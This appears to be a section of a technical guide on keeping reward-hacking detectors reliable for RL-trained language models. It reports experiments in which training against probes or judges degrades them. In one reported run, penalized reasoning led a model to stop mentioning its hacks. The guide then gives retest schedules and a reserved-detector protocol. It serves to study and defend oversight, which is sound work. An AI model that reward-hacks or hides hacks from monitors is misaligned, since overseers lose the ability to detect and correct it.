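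They then fed a fixed set of known hacks through the trained models. The original monitor still detected nearly all of them after reward shaping, but no longer detected them after training with a direct loss penalty. The text was the same in both cases, so only changes in the activations can explain the difference.

Fel and colleagues found the same pattern in their reward-hacking experiments. Letting the gradient pass through the original probe badly damaged it even when hacking had stopped, but a newly fitted linear probe could still detect the behavior. Without that gradient, the original probe stayed largely reliable, though it was not fully protected because ordinary updates also move the activations.

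These experiments make reward shaping the safer choice, but they do not show that a detector used this way still catches new kinds of hack. Ustaomeroglu and Qu replayed old responses containing the three familiar exploits, and a model trained against a monitor might hack in ways those responses do not contain.

### An accidental penalty at Google

Training can unintentionally affect a detector. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, in a passage that Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

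During training, words about hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google removed access to the reasoning, the frequency of words about hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

A developer who counted those words would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the features, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, and the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46.

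### Spillover to detectors that training never used

One precaution is to train with one detector and keep another for testing, but this does not always work. It worked when Jiang and colleagues' text-based detector failed. In other experiments, training against one detector sometimes made the held-out detector worse.

In those experiments, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on short coding problems that were easy to hard-code. In each run, they penalized the model using one detector and tracked several others. The detectors were a weaker and a stronger language-model judge, each with and without access to the model's reasoning, and two probes. The researchers always computed the probe scores by running the responses through a frozen copy of the original model, so training could change those scores only by changing what the model wrote, not by shifting its activations.

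The researchers distinguished two kinds of failure. Hacks *evade* a detector if they score lower than before, so that the old threshold misses them. Training *degrades* a detector if it becomes harder to tell hacks from honest answers at any threshold. They measured the second with

d′ = (average score of hacks − average score of honest answers) / standard deviation

If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2).

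Suppose a detector's scores average 0.8 on hacks and 0.4 on honest answers, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each. With a threshold of 0.6, it catches 98% of hacks. If both averages then fall by 0.3, d′ is still 4 and the AUROC is still 0.998, but the detector catches only 16% of hacks. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would restore its original performance, though no change of threshold could make up for a fall in d′.

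Penalizing the model with a probe tended to degrade all the judges, and penalizing it with a weak judge tended to degrade the probes. Penalizing it with the strong judge made most of the other detectors better at separating hacks from honest answers. In one run with the weak judge as the penalty, both probes fell to chance, and the AUROC of the strong judge with access to the reasoning fell from 0.996 to 0.810. That judge still rated the hacks as suspicious, but it had begun to rate honest answers as suspicious too.

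The estimates are uncertain because they come from a few dozen runs of one model in one environment. Most detectors also degraded slightly when the researchers used no penalty, so anyone who repeats the experiment needs to include runs without one for comparison. The results show that keeping a detector out of training does not guarantee that it will keep working, but they are not enough to predict which pairs of detectors will affect each other.

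### A retest schedule

| What changed | Which claims lapse | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| quantization | detection and false-alarm rates at the fixed threshold | known hacks and honest responses |
| fine-tuning or more RL, without the detector | all claims about the current policy | known hacks, then new responses from the updated model |
| training or data filtering with the detector | all claims about the current policy | new exploits, which someone finds and labels without using the detector |
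| a new environment, tool or grader | claims about the set of environments in use | familiar exploits in the new setting, and any that emerge there |
| a different model | all claims about a probe or steering direction, and a judge's measured rates | everything, after rebuilding any probe or direction with a frozen recipe |
| a new threshold, a repaired probe or a new version of the judge | all claims about the old detector | known hacks, and new exploits if the designers have studied the old test families |

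A lapsed claim may still be true. The old result is evidence about the old combination of model and detector, and developers should report it with its date. For a steering direction, they also need to repeat the tests of its side effects on the changed model.

Developers can store, say, 100 known hacks and 300 honest responses, and feed the same text through each new version of the model. This takes little time and needs no new labels. If a probe still flags all 100 hacks, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate for hacks like these is 97%. If it flags none of the honest responses, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is 1%.

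Rerunning a probe on stored responses shows only whether the model's activations have changed too much for the probe to work. A judge that reads text will give the stored responses much the same scores however the model changes, so rerunning it is useful only when the judge itself changes. To find out whether the model's behavior has changed, developers need to collect and label new responses.

Failing the quick check is a good reason to stop relying on a detector until someone repairs it. Passing is weaker evidence that the detector still works, because the stored hacks belong to known families and were produced by an earlier policy.

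Running new responses through a frozen copy of the original model prevents drift in the activations that a probe reads, but it requires an extra forward pass. Fel and colleagues used a frozen copy to supply rewards that discouraged harmful answers. This reduced harmfulness more than continually updated probes did at the same level of usefulness, and detection in the trained model held up better. But the frozen copy still processes text written by the new model, so it doesn't protect against changes in that text.

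A full test with unfamiliar exploit families is worth running after the detector has influenced training, after a major change of environment, or before a developer claims that the detector will catch the current model's new hacks. Three such tests with 12 families each would use up 36 families. A team that cannot find that many can make a narrower claim between full tests, such as that the detector still catches known exploits.

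**The reserved detector.** At least one detector should stay out of every decision about training:

1. Before training, name the detector, freeze it and give it to a keeper.
2. Choose one that uses different evidence from the detector in the reward. In a small trial run, check whether training against one degrades the other, and include a run without a penalty for comparison.
3. Do not use its scores to set rewards, filter data, tune settings, stop runs early or choose among saved models.
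4. Run it at a few dates fixed in advance. In the spillover experiments, detectors usually degraded gradually, so a test only at the end could come too late.
5. Decide beforehand what an alarm will lead to, and record every time the result changes what the team does.

The last two steps conflict with the third. A team that stops a run because of an alarm has used the reserved detector to make a decision, and ignoring the alarm would be worse. The danger comes from retraining until the alarm stops. Suppose a team trains five versions of a model, all of which hack, and the detector has an independent 20% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. After changing the training in response to an alarm, the team should treat that detector as used and test the next version with another one kept in reserve.
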